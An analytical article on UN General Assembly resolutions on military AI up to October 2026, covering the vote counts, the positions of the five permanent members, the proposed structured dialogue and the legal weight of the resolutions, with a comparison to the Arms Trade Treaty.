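China supported a new UN process and, according to Just Security, accused the absent United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. Russia did not object to a dialogue, provided that decisions were made by consensus and all the major powers took part. The second condition gives the United States influence even if it stays away. As long as Washington refuses to attend, Russia can say the talks don't meet its terms, and neither country has to oppose a specific rule.

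Just Security suggests that a process is universal if every state can join, whether or not all of them do. This is a sensible test of legitimacy, because otherwise any large country could discredit a forum by leaving it. But it is a poor test of whether an agreement will work. For example, an agreement on how long analysts must have to review a target would not have slowed the American campaign in Iran if the United States had not joined the agreement.

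The meeting had no power to negotiate a text. Klare reports that participants agreed on little more than the value of further consultations, and that South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, asked states to spend the following months thinking about what the Assembly should do next. The resolution also required the UN's disarmament office to give the First Committee a "written factual summary", as UNODA notes. Such a summary records what participants said, so it doesn't need their approval or commit them to anything.

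### The draft of October 2026

The First Committee approved the third text on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour, eight more than in the committee a year earlier. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, which cites South Korea's foreign ministry, does not include the number of opponents or abstentions, or how the permanent members of the Security Council voted. No count from the full Assembly had been widely reported by 5 December.

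The main new element is a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. This is more than a single meeting but probably less than the open-ended working group that many states wanted in June. A UN working group normally has a chair, a mandate and a duty to report, and governments negotiate its conclusions line by line. "Dialogue" suggests discussion without a duty to report. The sponsors may also have been cautious because the committee voted three weeks before the CCW's parties decided what to do about autonomous weapons.

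At the same time, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. Its director, Robin Geiss, said the institute would also develop voluntary guidelines for industry and study how armed groups misuse AI. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) quotes Geiss as saying that UNIDIR's new centre on AI, which hosts the forum, had received money from all five permanent members of the Security Council. If so, the United States and Russia both helped fund UN research on military AI, though they had voted against UN talks on it. The most likely explanation is that research does not create binding obligations.

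### Debates in the Security Council

The Security Council has discussed AI several times without adopting rules. Britain convened the first formal meeting on 18 July 2023, on opportunities and risks for peace and security. The United States convened the second in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Members met informally in April 2025 to discuss safe and trustworthy AI. South Korea held an open debate in September 2025 and counted about 80 states and observers taking part. Guterres said at the debate that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". Less than eleven months after Blinken chaired the council's meeting on AI, the United States opposed a three-day exchange of views.

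### How the five permanent members voted

| State | Military AI, December 2024 | Military AI, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Nuclear command, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | For | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| France | For | For | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | For | For | For | Against |
| United States | For | Against | Against | Against |

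The five were most willing to support the resolution that required the least of them. Three of them voted for resolution 80/58, two for the resolution on autonomous weapons, and none for the one on nuclear command. China likewise supported a general discussion but abstained when the subject was a particular class of weapon or its own nuclear forces.

### What a majority without the United States and Russia is worth

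Votes in favour rose from 159 in 2024 to 167 in 2025, but more states voted the second time. The first vote took place on Christmas Eve, and 27 of the 193 members did not vote, compared with 16 the next year. Among those who voted, the share in favour fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.4%. Overall support has changed little, though the resolutions have lost one very important supporter.

The resolutions on military AI have little legal value. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions can help to show that a customary rule exists. It found that the resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not show this, because large numbers of states had voted against them or abstained. The military AI resolutions had only five opponents, but in a 1969 judgment the court had also looked for the practice of states "whose interests are specially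 affected". On military AI, those surely include the United States, Russia and Israel. A lawyer could reply that countries where armies use these systems are specially affected too. The larger difficulty is that the resolutions contain almost nothing that could become a rule, and their clearest legal statement, that existing law applies, adds no new duty.

The votes have achieved more politically. Despite the opposition, they produced the first UN report and the first UN meeting on military AI, and they gave countries with no seat at a REAIM summit a chance to speak.

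The Arms Trade Treaty shows that a majority can also go much further than it has on AI. In 2006 the United States cast the only vote against starting work on the treaty. In 2009, under a new president, it changed its position on condition that negotiations proceed by consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013, so supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined, so two of the largest arms exporters are not bound. A country that votes no can later change its position, and a majority can finish a treaty without the objectors, though it can't make them obey it. Military AI is at a much earlier stage, because nobody has yet proposed a treaty text for majority approval.

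The rules of the structured dialogue will matter more than the size of the next vote. On the same morning that the United States opposed three days of talks on military AI, it joined the consensus on a permanent UN mechanism for cyber security, which works by consensus and will cost nearly $1 million in its first year. This supports Just Security's suggestion that a consensus rule might bring both Washington and Moscow into talks on military AI, though the current US administration seems more hostile to a UN role in AI than in cyber security.

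Consensus would give the United States and Russia the veto they already have in the CCW, where they used it to weaken the text on autonomous weapons. The sponsors could avoid this by requiring consensus only for rules meant to bind states and letting a majority adopt practical guidance, for instance on testing or buying systems from abroad. The two countries might ignore the guidance, but a defence ministry in Kenya or Peru about to buy its first targeting software could still use it.
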